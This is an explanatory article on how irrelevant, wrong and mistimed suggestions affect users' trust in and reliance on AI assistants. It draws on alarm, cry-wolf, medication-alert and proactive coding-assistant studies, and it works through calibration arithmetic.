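# How irrelevant suggestions cost an AI assistant its users' trust, and how to keep trust matched to reliability

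## What trust, reliance and an irrelevant suggestion are

Many AI assistants make suggestions without being asked. A programming assistant proposes edits while its user types, and a personal agent may draft a reply to a message its owner hasn't opened. The value of these suggestions depends on how good they are and on whether people still look at them after weeks of use. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have investigated this second condition since the 1980s as "trust in automation".

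A programmer is looking for a bug that makes some of an online shop's invoices come out a cent short. She opens the file that adds up each order, and the assistant offers to rename a variable from "t" to "total". The new name would be better, but she dismisses the offer and goes on looking. The assistant offers the same rename in the next function, then proposes putting the file's import lines in alphabetical order, then suggests the rename twice more. By now she has stopped reading the suggestions and presses Escape whenever a box appears. In the sixth box, the assistant proposes rounding the tax once, after adding up the order, instead of on every line. This would have fixed the bug, but she dismisses it without reading it.

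All six suggestions in this invented case were correct, so the assistant would get a perfect score on a test of correctness alone. But the first five were irrelevant, meaning that they did not bear on what she was trying to do. The assistant may have predicted accurately that she would want the better name some day. However, an accurate prediction does not by itself mean that anyone needs an intervention, as Joonhee Lee (2026) points out in *Proactive Computing*, a survey of systems that act before their users ask.

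She can usually recognise an irrelevant suggestion at a glance, because she knows what she is looking for. But she judges relevance by her own theory of the bug, so she can misjudge a suggestion when that theory is wrong, which matters for the sixth box. If she believes the fault is in the discount code, a change to how tax is rounded will look like more tidying, even when she reads it carefully.

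A wrong suggestion bears on the task but is incorrect. Suppose the assistant had proposed a different rounding rule, still applied line by line. This would address the missing cent without fixing it, and would look as plausible on the screen as the real fix. She would have to rerun a faulty invoice to find out, and much other work has no such test. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports experiments in which an assistant that had been wrong on every earlier question was as persuasive as one that had always been right, unless participants learned the correct answers afterwards. If people notice irrelevance more easily than error, they may turn away from an assistant that makes irrelevant suggestions sooner than from one that makes wrong ones, even where the wrong ones do more harm. This is a conjecture, and few experiments test it by varying relevance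 alone.

A suggestion is mistimed when it is right and relevant but comes at a bad moment. If the rounding fix appears while the programmer is on the phone to a customer, she notices the interruption at once and may never take in the content. Mistimed suggestions need a different remedy, which is delay. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) found that postponing help raised acceptance by about 68 percentage points in scenarios where immediate help would have competed with the user's own work for computing power. A redundant suggestion gives the user something she already has, such as a test she wrote ten minutes ago. She will spot it as long as she remembers writing the test. The kinds can overlap, and the repeated rename was both irrelevant and redundant.

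Developers' complaints do not always fit these categories. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey about AI tools that comment on proposed code changes, 39% of developers reported too many comments, 16% reported duplicates, and 32% reported incorrect feedback that came from a lack of unwritten knowledge about the project. Duplicates count as redundant suggestions and incorrect feedback as wrong ones. "Too many" is harder to classify, because developers would make the same complaint about an excess of relevant comments as about an excess of irrelevant ones.

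### Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual has something to lose. Most later work repeats this definition. The agent may be a person or a machine. Because the definition depends on the user's goals, an assistant can be correct every time and still give its user little reason to trust it, if what it offers serves a goal she does not have at the time, such as a tidy file.

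Another popular definition, which the management scholars Mayer, Davis and Schoorman published in 1995, makes trust a willingness to be vulnerable to what someone else does. Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024), in *Trust Us*, reconcile the two by placing one before the other: people form an expectation about the system, weigh it against the risk, and so become willing or unwilling to depend on it. Trust in the everyday sense takes in both the expectation and the willingness. Both are states of mind. Reliance is what the person then does, that is, whether she acts on what the assistant offers. (Research on alarms divides reliance further, into acting on an alert and assuming that all is well when there is none.)

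Lee and See used a chain from social psychology to connect trust and reliance. Beliefs about a system shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent that last step. Someone who trusts a system may lack the time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. The programmer may think highly of her assistant and still press Escape because she can type the line faster than she can read the proposal. Wisniewski and colleagues give the example of a driver who says she trusts her navigation system to find the best way through rush hour, but then takes her usual road.

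People also commonly rely on AI they don't trust. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students called AI terrible at mathematics but still used it for help because nothing else was available at two in the morning. If a better tutor had been available at that hour, they would have relied on the AI less, even though their opinion of it would have been the same.

On average, people's trust in an automated system is only weakly related to their reliance on it. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) collected published correlations between trust ratings and reliance. The weighted average was 0.15, which means that differences in trust accounted for about 2% of the differences in reliance. Individual results ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, and the highest came from an experiment with six people. The journal version, *The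 relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024), also compared experiments that varied how reliable the automation was, and found that greater reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised reliance. The average correlation shows only that the more trusting people in a group are not much more likely to rely on the system. Studies that follow the same people over time are needed to show what happens when one person loses trust over a week of useless suggestions.

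Lee and See also distinguished three bases of trust. "Performance" is the system's record of reliable, competent operation. "Process" is whether its way of working suits the situation and can achieve the user's goals, and "purpose" is whether people are using it for what its designers intended. Wrong suggestions damage the record of performance, while irrelevant ones seem mainly to weaken trust in the process. The programmer learns that the assistant writes sound code but doesn't understand what she is trying to do. The categories overlap, because Lee and See define performance by the user's goals too. Still, the distinction suggests how someone could keep a high opinion of an assistant's skill while ignoring everything it offers.

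### What the usual measures miss

The most common way to find out whether people trust a system is to ask them. According to Patton, the most cited questionnaire is one that Jian and colleagues published in 2000. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) reproduces a version of its twelve items. People rate from 1 to 7 how much they agree with statements such as "The system is deceptive", "I am wary of the system" and "The system is dependable". None of the items is about whether the system's output is relevant to the task, so the programmer could truthfully rate her assistant as honest and dependable even after she had stopped reading its output.

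Questionnaires also have practical limits. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) note in *Measurement of Trust in Automation* that researchers must either interrupt the work to ask questions or wait until it is over and rely on participants' memory. Researchers can also ask fewer questions at a time, but more often. For instance, *Adjust for Trust* (2025) used a rating at the end of each problem to predict what the user would do on the next.

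Outside the laboratory, the usual measure is the acceptance rate, the share of displayed suggestions that users accept. Some developers of code completion also use it as a training target. It is easy to collect and doesn't interrupt users, but a low rate can have several causes, and the rate alone doesn't show which one applies. *Long term static analysis rule quality monitoring using true negatives*, a paper from Amazon about automated code checks, notes that when developers often ignore a rule's recommendations, the rule may be raising false alarms or giving advice they can't act on. Even correct suggestions can have a low acceptance rate. In *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025), 60% of valid comments from human reviewers on GitHub projects led to changes in the code, compared with 0.9% to 19.2% of valid comments from AI tools, depending on the tool.

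Engineers at Google judge the reports from their code-analysis tools by how developers react to them. If a tool reports a real fault but the developer does not understand it and so does nothing, they count the report as an "effective false positive". By the same standard, a technically mistaken warning can be useful if it leads someone to write clearer code. This is a sensible way to judge whether a tool is achieving anything, but it would count all six suggestions to the programmer working on her invoices as false positives, including the one that would have fixed the bug. High acceptance can also mislead. Kohn and colleagues warn that busy people may go along with a system because they have no attention to spare, and an observer could mistake that for trust.

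Laboratory studies can do better by asking participants for their own answer before showing them the AI's advice. Participants may then revise their answer, and researchers count how often they switch to the AI's answer when the two differ. This separates the AI's influence from cases in which the person would have agreed with it anyway. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 20 collected a first answer in this way. The method suits a doctor reading a scan better than it suits a programmer writing code, because an unrequested suggestion usually arrives before the user has formed an answer to switch from. Researchers also need to check which answers were correct, because the count includes switches to wrong answers as well as right ones.

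Betting gives people a financial reason to answer carefully. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), participants judged whether an AI's answer was correct and bet up to ten cents on their judgement. A related method is the trust game, in which a player chooses how much money to send to a partner, knowing that the sum may triple on the way and that the partner might return none of it. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had people play this game after chatting with an AI. The bets are closer to an actual task than the game is, but they require people to consider every answer, so they can't detect users who have stopped looking at the answers.

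### Calibrated trust in numbers

Most design work in this area aims for trust that matches what the system can do, so more trust is an improvement only where users had too little. Lee and See call such matched trust calibrated. It rises and falls with the assistant's actual reliability on the task at hand. Poor calibration corresponds to two errors of behaviour, over-reliance (accepting suggestions one should reject) and under-reliance (rejecting suggestions one should accept).

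Suppose an assistant shows 100 suggestions, 80 good and 20 bad. Its precision, the share of the suggestions it shows that are warranted, is 80%. The user accepts 60 of the good suggestions and 10 of the bad ones.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good suggestions | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Bad suggestions | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Her under-reliance is 20 out of 80, or 25%. Her over-reliance is 10 out of 20, or 50%. She is too suspicious and too credulous in the same afternoon, and no single score can show it. If she rates her trust at 5 out of 7, the rating looks about right for an assistant that is good four times in five. The acceptance rate of 70% is no more informative, since users with very different habits can share it:

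| | Good accepted (of 80) | Bad accepted (of 20) | Acceptance rate | Under-reliance | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| This user | 60 | 10 | 70% | 25% | 50% |
| A discerning user | 70 | 0 | 70% | 12.5% | 0% |
| A user misled by every bad suggestion | 50 | 20 | 70% | 37.5% | 100% |

The first user would have made more correct decisions by accepting every suggestion. She made 70 correct decisions out of 100, taking 60 good suggestions and refusing 10 bad ones, while accepting everything would have given her 80. Patton notes that people working with automation often do worse than the automation would have done alone. Her choices were still better than accepting everything if accepting a bad suggestion does more than twice as much harm as missing a good one.

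Trust that is calibrated on average can still be wrong for particular kinds of suggestion. Suppose 50 of the 100 suggestions concern tests, and 48 of those are good, while the other 50 concern arithmetic with money, and 32 of those are good. A user who expects the assistant to be right 80% of the time is correct overall, but she trusts it too little on tests (96% good) and too much on money (64%). Lee and See use the term "functional specificity" for trust that varies between such parts of a system. A user who gets mostly irrelevant suggestions has little chance to develop it, because she follows too few relevant ones through to a result.

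All these figures depend on what "good" means. If it means only "correct", an irrelevant suggestion, such as a sound but pointless rename, counts among the 80 good ones, and the user who sensibly rejects it adds to her under-reliance. Suppose that all 20 good suggestions she rejected were of that sort. If we count them as unwarranted instead, both her rates fall although her behaviour is the same. She accepted all 60 suggestions worth accepting, so her under-reliance drops from 25% to zero. She also accepted 10 of the 40 unwarranted ones, so her over-reliance falls from 50% to 25%.

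## False alarms in laboratories and hospitals

An alarm is about the simplest suggestion a machine can make, since it signals only that something is wrong. In a laboratory, researchers know whether each alarm is true, so they can set the system's precision in advance and watch how people respond. This is much harder with an assistant that proposes code. The best-known result is the cry-wolf effect, which means that after many false alarms, people respond slowly to later alarms or stop responding.

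In 2001, the human factors researcher Joachim Meyer distinguished two ways people can depend on such a system. Compliance means acting on an alert, as when a nurse goes to a patient's bed because a monitor beeps. Reliance on silence means assuming that all is well when there is no alert, as when she gets on with her paperwork because the monitor is quiet. In principle, compliance should depend on precision, the share of alerts that are warranted, and reliance on silence should depend on how often nothing is wrong when the system is quiet. If a monitor beeps too often but never misses an emergency, the nurse has reason to doubt its beeps but not its silence.

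### Why a good detector can give mostly false alarms

Precision depends on how common the problem is as well as on how good the detector is. Suppose the monitor covers 1,000 patients, of whom 5% (50 people) have the problem it detects. Its hit rate is 90%, so it gives an alert for 45 of them. Its false-alarm rate is 10%, so it also gives an alert for 95 of the 950 patients who are fine. That makes 140 alerts, of which 45, or about 32%, are warranted. With b for the base rate, h for the hit rate and f for the false-alarm rate, the general formula is:

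precision = bh / (bh + (1 − b)f) = 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.095) ≈ 0.32

The same monitor is silent for 860 patients and right about 855 of them. As the problem becomes rarer, its silence becomes more dependable and its alerts less so, although the detector hasn't changed:

| Base rate | Alerts that are warranted | Silences that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 90% |
| 20% | 69% | 97.3% |
| 5% | 32% | 99.4% |
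| 1% | 8% | 99.9% |

At a base rate of 5%, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to below 5% for half the alerts to be warranted. A designer can lower the rate by making the alarm harder to trigger, but the same detector will then miss more real problems.

The same arithmetic applies to an assistant that decides when to offer help. If a user wants help at one moment in twenty, and the assistant judges nine moments in ten correctly, it will make about two unwanted offers for every wanted one.

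### False alarms and trust in silence

In the technical report *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, which became a journal paper the next year, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested whether the two behaviours have separate causes. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting ball in place while they watched a gauge that took mental arithmetic to read. One group had no help with the gauge. A second had a voice alert that went off every time the gauge left its safe range and at no other time. The third group's alert caught all 40 failures in 80 trials but added 32 false alarms. The fourth group's alert gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The experimenters told the students which kind of error to expect.

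As the theory predicts, misses lowered only students' reliance on the alert's silence. Students with the miss-prone alert kept an eye on the gauge and so tracked the ball less well than those with the perfect alert, but they responded to the voice in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as the perfect-alert group. False alarms lowered both reliance on silence and compliance with the alerts. Students who had experienced them took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alert, while students with no alert at all noticed a failure in 0.91 seconds. The false-alarm group accepted 93% of the true alerts and 35% of the false ones, so they were mostly checking the gauge before they answered, not ignoring the voice. Their tracking also suffered while the alert was silent, even though its silence was never wrong.

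Dixon and colleagues offer three possible explanations. Frequent alerts may disrupt attention, or false alarms may be so noticeable that people come to regard the whole system as error-prone. People may also look at the gauge early to be ready for the next alert. They had good reason to do so, because an alert came on 72 of the 80 trials in the false-alarm group. Some of these early looks may therefore have been preparation rather than a sign that people distrusted the system when it was silent.

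A later experiment avoided this complication. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, had 60 students search blurred grids of digits for the number 3. Before each grid, a red cue predicted that the 3 was there or a green cue predicted that it wasn't. In two groups, red cues were right 90% of the time, and green cues were right 75% of the time in one group and 95% in the other. In the other two groups, the red and green figures were swapped. The accuracy of one cue should not affect how much people follow the other. Students' compliance with red cues was indeed the same however accurate the green ones were, but their reliance on green cues did depend on the accuracy of the red ones. When red cues were right only 75% of the time, green cues had no measurable influence on students' answers, even though they were right 90% of the time.

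This supports the asymmetry that Dixon and colleagues found. It also counts against the idea that false alarms do more harm only because they are easier to notice, since every trial had a visible cue and ended with feedback. However, each group had only about 15 students, and the effect does not appear in every experiment. Wiczorek and Meyer used a similar search task in their 2016 study, *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, and let students give up a few points to look again. When the instructions described the task as cancer screening, students with a system prone to false alarms often re-checked both its alarms and its all-clears. They re-checked both much less when the same task was described as sorting two kinds of tissue. People who fear missing something may take false alarms as a reason to doubt the all-clears too.

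More false alarms can even improve people's performance on their other tasks. Wickens and Colcombe gave student pilots alerts about approaching aircraft in an experiment reported in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (2007). As the alerts became more prone to false alarms, the pilots complied less but did better at a tracking task that stood in for flying. The alerts with more false alarms also had fewer misses, so the pilots had less need to watch the traffic when the system was quiet.

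Users' reliance on an AI assistant's silence matters most when the assistant also checks their work. A programmer may take a lack of comments on her code as a sign that it is sound. None of these experiments tested whether the asymmetry carries over from alarms to assistants. If it does, a run of irrelevant comments would make her doubt the assistant's silence as well as its comments, and she would go back to checking everything herself.

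### What people do when most alarms are false

Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, ran four experiments in which 256 students acted as operators in a chemical plant. The students did arithmetic while an alarm system flagged containers of faulty product. About six containers went by each minute, and the students had five seconds to act on each. Every group's alarm system had a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 40%. The five groups differed only in the proportion of faulty containers, which gave their alarms a precision of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%. Students had 100 practice trials, with a buzzer for every wrong decision, and then the experimenters told them the true figures.

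In the first experiment, the 56 students could not check whether an alarm was right. Of the 21 whose alarms were right 70% or 90% of the time, 16 responded to nearly all of them. Of the other 35, whose alarms were right half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them, 16 responded to some and ignored the rest, and three responded to nearly all.

The students who appeared to trust the alarms least were acting sensibly by ignoring them. A correct decision earned two points, and either kind of mistake lost two. At a precision of 30%, someone who ignores 100 alarms makes 70 correct decisions. Many people instead respond to roughly the share of alarms that they expect to be true, which psychologists call probability matching. Someone who responds to 30 of the 100 alarms at random will catch about 9 true ones and correctly ignore about 49 false ones, making only 58 correct decisions. Students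 in the low-precision groups also got more arithmetic done.

The same reasoning gives a rule for any alert that the user can't check. Acting on it pays when

precision × benefit of acting on a warranted alert > (1 − precision) × cost of acting on an unwarranted one

At a precision of 32%, responding to every alarm is worthwhile only if the benefit of responding to a true alarm is more than about 2.1 times the loss from responding to a false one. In a real chemical plant, the benefit could be thousands of times the loss, and Manzey and colleagues recommend requiring operators in such places to respond to every alarm.

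The second experiment gave 80 new students a button for checking an alarm against reliable data. A check took about eight seconds, during which they could do no arithmetic. The button almost eliminated the cry-wolf effect. In the two groups whose alarms were right 10% or 30% of the time, nobody ignored more than 90% of the alarms, and only two students ignored more than half. Most students checked nearly every alarm, even when nine out of ten checks confirmed that it was false, so they responded correctly to 98% of alarms at a precision of 10%. At a precision of 70%, more of them acted without checking, and they responded correctly to only 82%. Checking left less time for arithmetic. At precisions of 50% or less, students completed about 61 orders on average, compared with 75 in the first experiment.

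Making the check longer had little effect. In the third experiment, checking took about 14 seconds, and only three of 60 students ignored more than 80% of their alarms. Adding another task in the fourth experiment had a larger effect. At a precision of 10%, students went back to ignoring most alarms, though at 30% and 50% checking was still the most common response.

Users can check an AI assistant's suggestion by reading it. These results give some hope that they will keep doing so as long as it takes little effort and they aren't too busy. But a check in the experiments always gave the right answer, while a programmer who reads a suggestion may still misjudge it. The students also worked for less than half an hour after their practice, and they might not have kept checking at that rate for a month.

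People's habits change even within an hour. Schuler and Yang, in *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, followed 41 students through 100 trials with an aid whose alerts were right 70% of the time. On average, students acted on 29% of alerts without checking during the first quarter of the session and on 54% during the last. But by the end, 16 students were following more than 90% of alerts without checking, and 15 fewer than 10%. An acceptance rate of about half across all of an assistant's users could hide the same division.

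### False alarms that drivers could understand

In all these experiments, false alarms were simply errors. Lees and Lee (2007), in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, asked whether it matters if people can see why an alarm went off. Sixty-four drivers each spent about 27 minutes in a simulator and met 17 traffic events, five of which required them to brake or swerve. One group had no collision warnings. A second had an accurate system that warned them only of the five dangerous events. Drivers in the other two groups heard 17 warnings, of which only those five (29%) were warranted.

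These last two groups differed in when the 12 unneeded warnings came. For one group, the warnings coincided with a visible event, such as a parked car moving slightly or the car in front slowing down to turn, so the drivers could see what had triggered them. For the other group, the warnings came 100 metres before or after such an event and seemed random.

After the drive, people rated their trust in the system from 1 to 5. Ratings averaged 3.8 for the system with understandable warnings and 2.5 for the one with baffling warnings, although both had the same precision. The accurate system averaged 3.3, which was not reliably different from 3.8. Behaviour followed the same pattern in four of the five dangerous events. Drivers who had heard understandable warnings braked more often than drivers with the accurate system, while those who had heard baffling warnings braked less and swerved more.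 The groups did not differ in the fifth event, in which a parked car suddenly pulled out.

Lees and Lee explain this with the bases of trust that Lee had helped to define: performance, process and purpose. Both faulty systems performed badly, but drivers learned how the system worked from the understandable warnings, which may also have drawn their attention to hazards they would otherwise have underestimated. The study was small and lasted one drive. Lees and Lee caution that drivers could come to find the unneeded warnings annoying.

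An unneeded suggestion may therefore do little harm to trust if the user can see what prompted it and it concerns what she is doing. Suppose the assistant tells the programmer that an invoice total could be negative, when she has already handled that case two lines further down. The suggestion still shows her that the assistant is following the calculation. She can also see why the assistant offers to rename "t", but those offers don't help her predict when it will have something useful to say about the missing cent. The drivers' unneeded warnings were all about avoiding a collision, which the drivers were trying to do anyway. In the terms used here, the warnings were redundant, not irrelevant, so the experiment can't show that an explanation would keep a suggestion unrelated to the task from harming trust.

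### Medication alerts and reminders

Medicine has the longest record of what happens when software interrupts experts many times a day. When a doctor orders a drug, the hospital's computer may warn of an interaction with another drug or an allergy. Other messages remind clinicians about vaccinations and tests. Clinicians can usually override, or dismiss, these messages. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found override rates between 46% and 96%. In *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research* (2026), staff overrode 98% of the 850,672 medication alerts they saw in 2023.

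Many of these alerts have little to do with the patient or the person who sees them. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (2022) reports that only 28 of 382 reviewed alerts (7.3%) were clinically relevant. The researchers chose the drugs because doctors often overrode their alerts, so the share of all alerts that are relevant is probably higher. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes an alert that asked staff to verify a new inpatient's home medications. It also appeared when outpatient clinicians, to whom it was irrelevant, opened the record. A similar alert appeared too early, before the pharmacist had finished the first part of the job.

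"Alert fatigue", a common explanation for high override rates, covers at least two mechanisms. One is overload, in which clinicians receive too many messages to sort the useful ones from the rest. This calls for fewer uninformative alerts. The other is habituation, in which a particular message loses its effect as people get used to seeing it, and the remedy is to retire old alerts or change how they look.

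*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested both explanations on the records of 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York. Over three and a half years, they received about 1.3 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts. A typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts. About a quarter of the reminders were repeats, meaning the clinician had already seen the same message about the same patient that year.

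Clinicians who received more reminders accepted a smaller share of them. With each additional reminder per visit, the acceptance rate was 30% lower in relative terms (for example, 14% instead of 20%). Each five-percentage-point increase in the share of repeated reminders was associated with a further 10% relative drop. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference. To look for habituation, Ancker and colleagues followed six newly introduced reminders from their first month. Only one, for flu vaccination, showed an early peak and then a decline, probably because some patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere.

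The results favour overload, particularly overload with repeats, but they aren't conclusive. The study compared clinicians with one another and did not change what anyone saw. Clinicians with many reminders per visit may have had sicker patients and better reasons to decline. Clinicians who received more drug alerts also accepted more of their reminders, which goes against a simple version of overload. Six reminders are also few, especially as the clinicians had used the system for years and might already have become habituated to reminders in general. Ancker and colleagues cite an earlier trial in which responses to alerts about recruiting patients for research fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

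### How many overrides were justified

An override rate alone doesn't show whether clinicians were wrong to override. To find out, researchers ask pharmacists or doctors to go through patients' records and judge each decision. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, these judges considered between 29% and 100% of overrides appropriate. The figure was usually high for allergy alerts (63% to 100%) but varied widely for drug interaction alerts (0% to 95%).

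Even an appropriate override isn't necessarily a rejection of the alert. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (2013), a study of 496 overridden interaction alerts in primary care, clinicians gave the reason "will monitor as recommended" in 44% of cases and "will adjust dose as recommended" in 17%. If those clinicians meant what they selected, the alert influenced them even though the computer recorded an override. Some may have picked the quickest way to close the box. Reviewers judged 158 of the 496 overrides inappropriate, including many that put patients at risk of a dangerous fall in blood pressure.

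When people can hardly refuse an alert, they may follow it without trusting it. In *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026), mandatory alerts stopped 97% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54%, and reminders stopped 1%. Mandatory alerts leave doctors so little choice that the 97% is little evidence of trust.

### Filtering alerts by machine learning

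If most alerts are unwarranted, the obvious remedy is to show fewer. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* (2026) describes a machine-learning system at Sheba Medical Center in Israel that produced about a hundredth as many alerts as the hospital's older rules. The new alerts were five times more clinically relevant and led to over eight times as many prescription changes. The last figure probably compares rates per alert, in which case the total number of changes fell to about a twelfth, and the comparison doesn't show how many of the lost changes mattered to patients.

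Other evidence is at an earlier stage. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) notes that filters that learn from each prescriber's responses have proved feasible in single-site studies. *Computational Approaches to Penicillin Allergy De-labelling* (2026) describes a prototype that improved on conventional allergy alerts in tests on synthetic patients.

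*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) warns that an alert filter trained on users' responses may perpetuate their poor decisions. Its method uses facts about the patient instead. If a patient has already taken a drug without trouble, an allergy alert about that drug is probably false.

### Telling lost trust from sound judgement

Ignoring an alert can be a sound decision rather than a sign of lost trust. Manzey's students knew the precision of the alarms they ignored, and did well by ignoring them. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) makes the same point about hospitals, where an override may reflect a duplicate message or a justified clinical decision. One participant interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) had little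 trust in a poor system's alerts, perhaps rightly, and said, "we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved there".

One way to tell the two apart is to check whether people ignore the right alerts. In a study by Nanji and colleagues, included in the review by Poly and colleagues, clinicians overrode 77% of allergy alerts and 78% of alerts about patients' kidney function. Reviewers considered 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of the kidney overrides. Out of every 100 alerts of each kind, clinicians wrongly dismissed about 6 allergy alerts and 69 kidney alerts. Low precision can't justify wrongly dismissing that many kidney alerts. A filter trained on these clinicians' responses would have learned to hide both kinds.

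Researchers can also ask people how often they think the alerts are right. Manzey and colleagues did so after the practice trials, and most estimates were close to the actual rate. A clinician who ignores alerts and estimates that 10% are warranted has calibrated trust if that estimate is correct, but too little trust if the true figure is 60%.

The most direct test is to improve the precision and see whether people respond more often to the remaining alerts than they did to those same alerts before. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital retired irrelevant alerts. The two rates cover different sets of alerts, so the drop could occur without any recovery in trust or change in behaviour. If pharmacists override 93 of 100 alerts, and the hospital removes 50 that they always overrode, they will override 43 of the remaining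 50, which is 86%.

A user's distrust can also start out justified and become unwarranted without any change in her behaviour. After five irrelevant offers, the programmer with the faulty invoices had some reason to expect the sixth to be useless. But once she dismisses every box unread, she can't notice that the assistant has improved, and she may keep distrusting it after she no longer has good reason to.

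## A programming assistant that suggested too often

*Need Help?* by Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) reports the closest laboratory equivalent of the programmer's run of unwanted boxes. In the experiment, 65 students spent 40 minutes on Python tasks in a web-based code editor. For 20 minutes, each student had an ordinary chat assistant, which answered questions but couldn't see the student's code. For the other 20, the student had a proactive assistant, which could also read the code and offer suggestions unasked. Both assistants ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and students used them in random order. Twenty minutes with a proactive assistant is a short time, but few other experiments vary how often an assistant offers unasked suggestions and compare both people's work and their opinions.

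The tasks resembled small pieces of real work, such as extending the code of an online shop or analysing a year of sales figures. When a student stopped typing for five seconds, the proactive assistant could show three one-line summaries, each proposing, for example, a bug fix or a new feature. The student could open a summary to see the proposed code and copy it. The assistant then waited at least 20 seconds before offering more, although it offered debugging help immediately if a program failed. It never received the task description, so it had to infer the student's goal from the code.

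### Three versions of the assistant

Each student tried one of three versions. The standard version worked as just described. The preview version added a button that showed how a suggestion would change the student's own code. The persistent version was the standard one with a wait of 5 seconds instead of 20, five suggestions at a time instead of three, and no guiding prompts, which were apparently the instructions that listed eight kinds of useful suggestion. It could show at most 60 suggestions a minute, compared with nine for the standard version. The real rates must have been far lower, because students spent much of the time typing.

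| Version | Rise in share of tests passed, compared with plain chat | Students who preferred the proactive assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 18 percentage points | 90% |
| Preview | 12.1 percentage points | 80% |
| Persistent | 11.6 percentage points | 47% |

All three versions helped students pass more tests, and each improvement was statistically significant. The differences between the improvements could easily be due to chance, since each figure has a margin of five or six points either way. The persistent version helped about as much as the preview version, but far fewer students preferred it to plain chat, and that difference was statistically significant.

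Chen and colleagues asked students to rate each assistant's usefulness from 1 to 10, then inferred from the two ratings which one they preferred. Students who rated both the same were presumably counted as not preferring the proactive assistant, so the 47% figure doesn't mean that the other 53% preferred plain chat. Still, many students did not rate the proactive assistant as more useful, even though it improved their results on average. Their ratings may partly reflect how pleasant it was to work with.

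Plain chat was also a weak comparison because it couldn't see the code. One student called it "pretty useless" for that reason. Participants may therefore have preferred the proactive assistant partly because it could read the file. But all three versions of that assistant could read the file, so this can't explain why the persistent version did worse than the other two.

### More opened, fewer copied

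Students with the standard version opened an average of 6.4 suggestions per task and copied 3.1 (48%). Students with the persistent version opened 9.5 and copied 2.1 (22%). They therefore opened 7.4 suggestions per task without copying them, compared with 3.3 for students with the standard version.

These figures are consistent with students reading more useless suggestions to find fewer useful ones. However, Chen and colleagues later added statistical tests and found no significant differences in use between the versions. Measuring use by copying also misses cases where a student reads a suggestion, takes the idea and types it herself.

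Students opened more suggestions with the persistent version, though we would expect them to open fewer if they had stopped paying attention, as the programmer with the faulty invoices did. But that version also displayed far more suggestions, and without knowing how many, we can't tell whether the share that students opened rose or fell. Twenty minutes may also be too short for students to form a habit of ignoring suggestions.

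### How often is too often

No single frequency suits everyone. *ProactiveVA* (2025) describes an assistant for exploring data in charts that lets users set how long it waits before stepping in. Six users shortened the wait from three seconds to one. One did so early on because they were having difficulty with the system. Another later returned to three seconds after settling on a clearer strategy and wanting less help, so no fixed setting would have suited that user throughout.

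The effort it takes to ignore a suggestion matters too. In *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (Zhang, Davis and colleagues, 2026), 16 employees of a large software company wrote for a week with AI "partners" they had set up themselves. A writer might create one partner to look for missing evidence and another to argue the opposite case. When the writer paused, finished a sentence or selected some text, up to two partners could each put a small tag beside the text. Each tag faded after 15 seconds unless the writer clicked it.

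The writers ignored 641 of 1,100 tags, or 58%. They still rated the help 8.1 out of 10 for helpfulness on average, and their satisfaction rose over the week. They could ignore a tag by continuing to type. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026), by contrast, one developer complained that "dismissing the dialog is annoying". Zhang and colleagues did not compare different frequencies, and people may judge partners they designed more kindly. Still, their results show that people can ignore most of an assistant's suggestions and remain happy with it.

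### Complaints about relevance and correctness

Chen and colleagues asked students to explain their ratings. Those who disliked the persistent version often called it "distracting" or "annoying". Across all three versions, students who didn't prefer the proactive assistant mainly said that they were more used to ordinary chat or that the suggestions were irrelevant. One wrote that the suggestions "did not seem useful to the particular tasks", but none of these students mentioned correctness.

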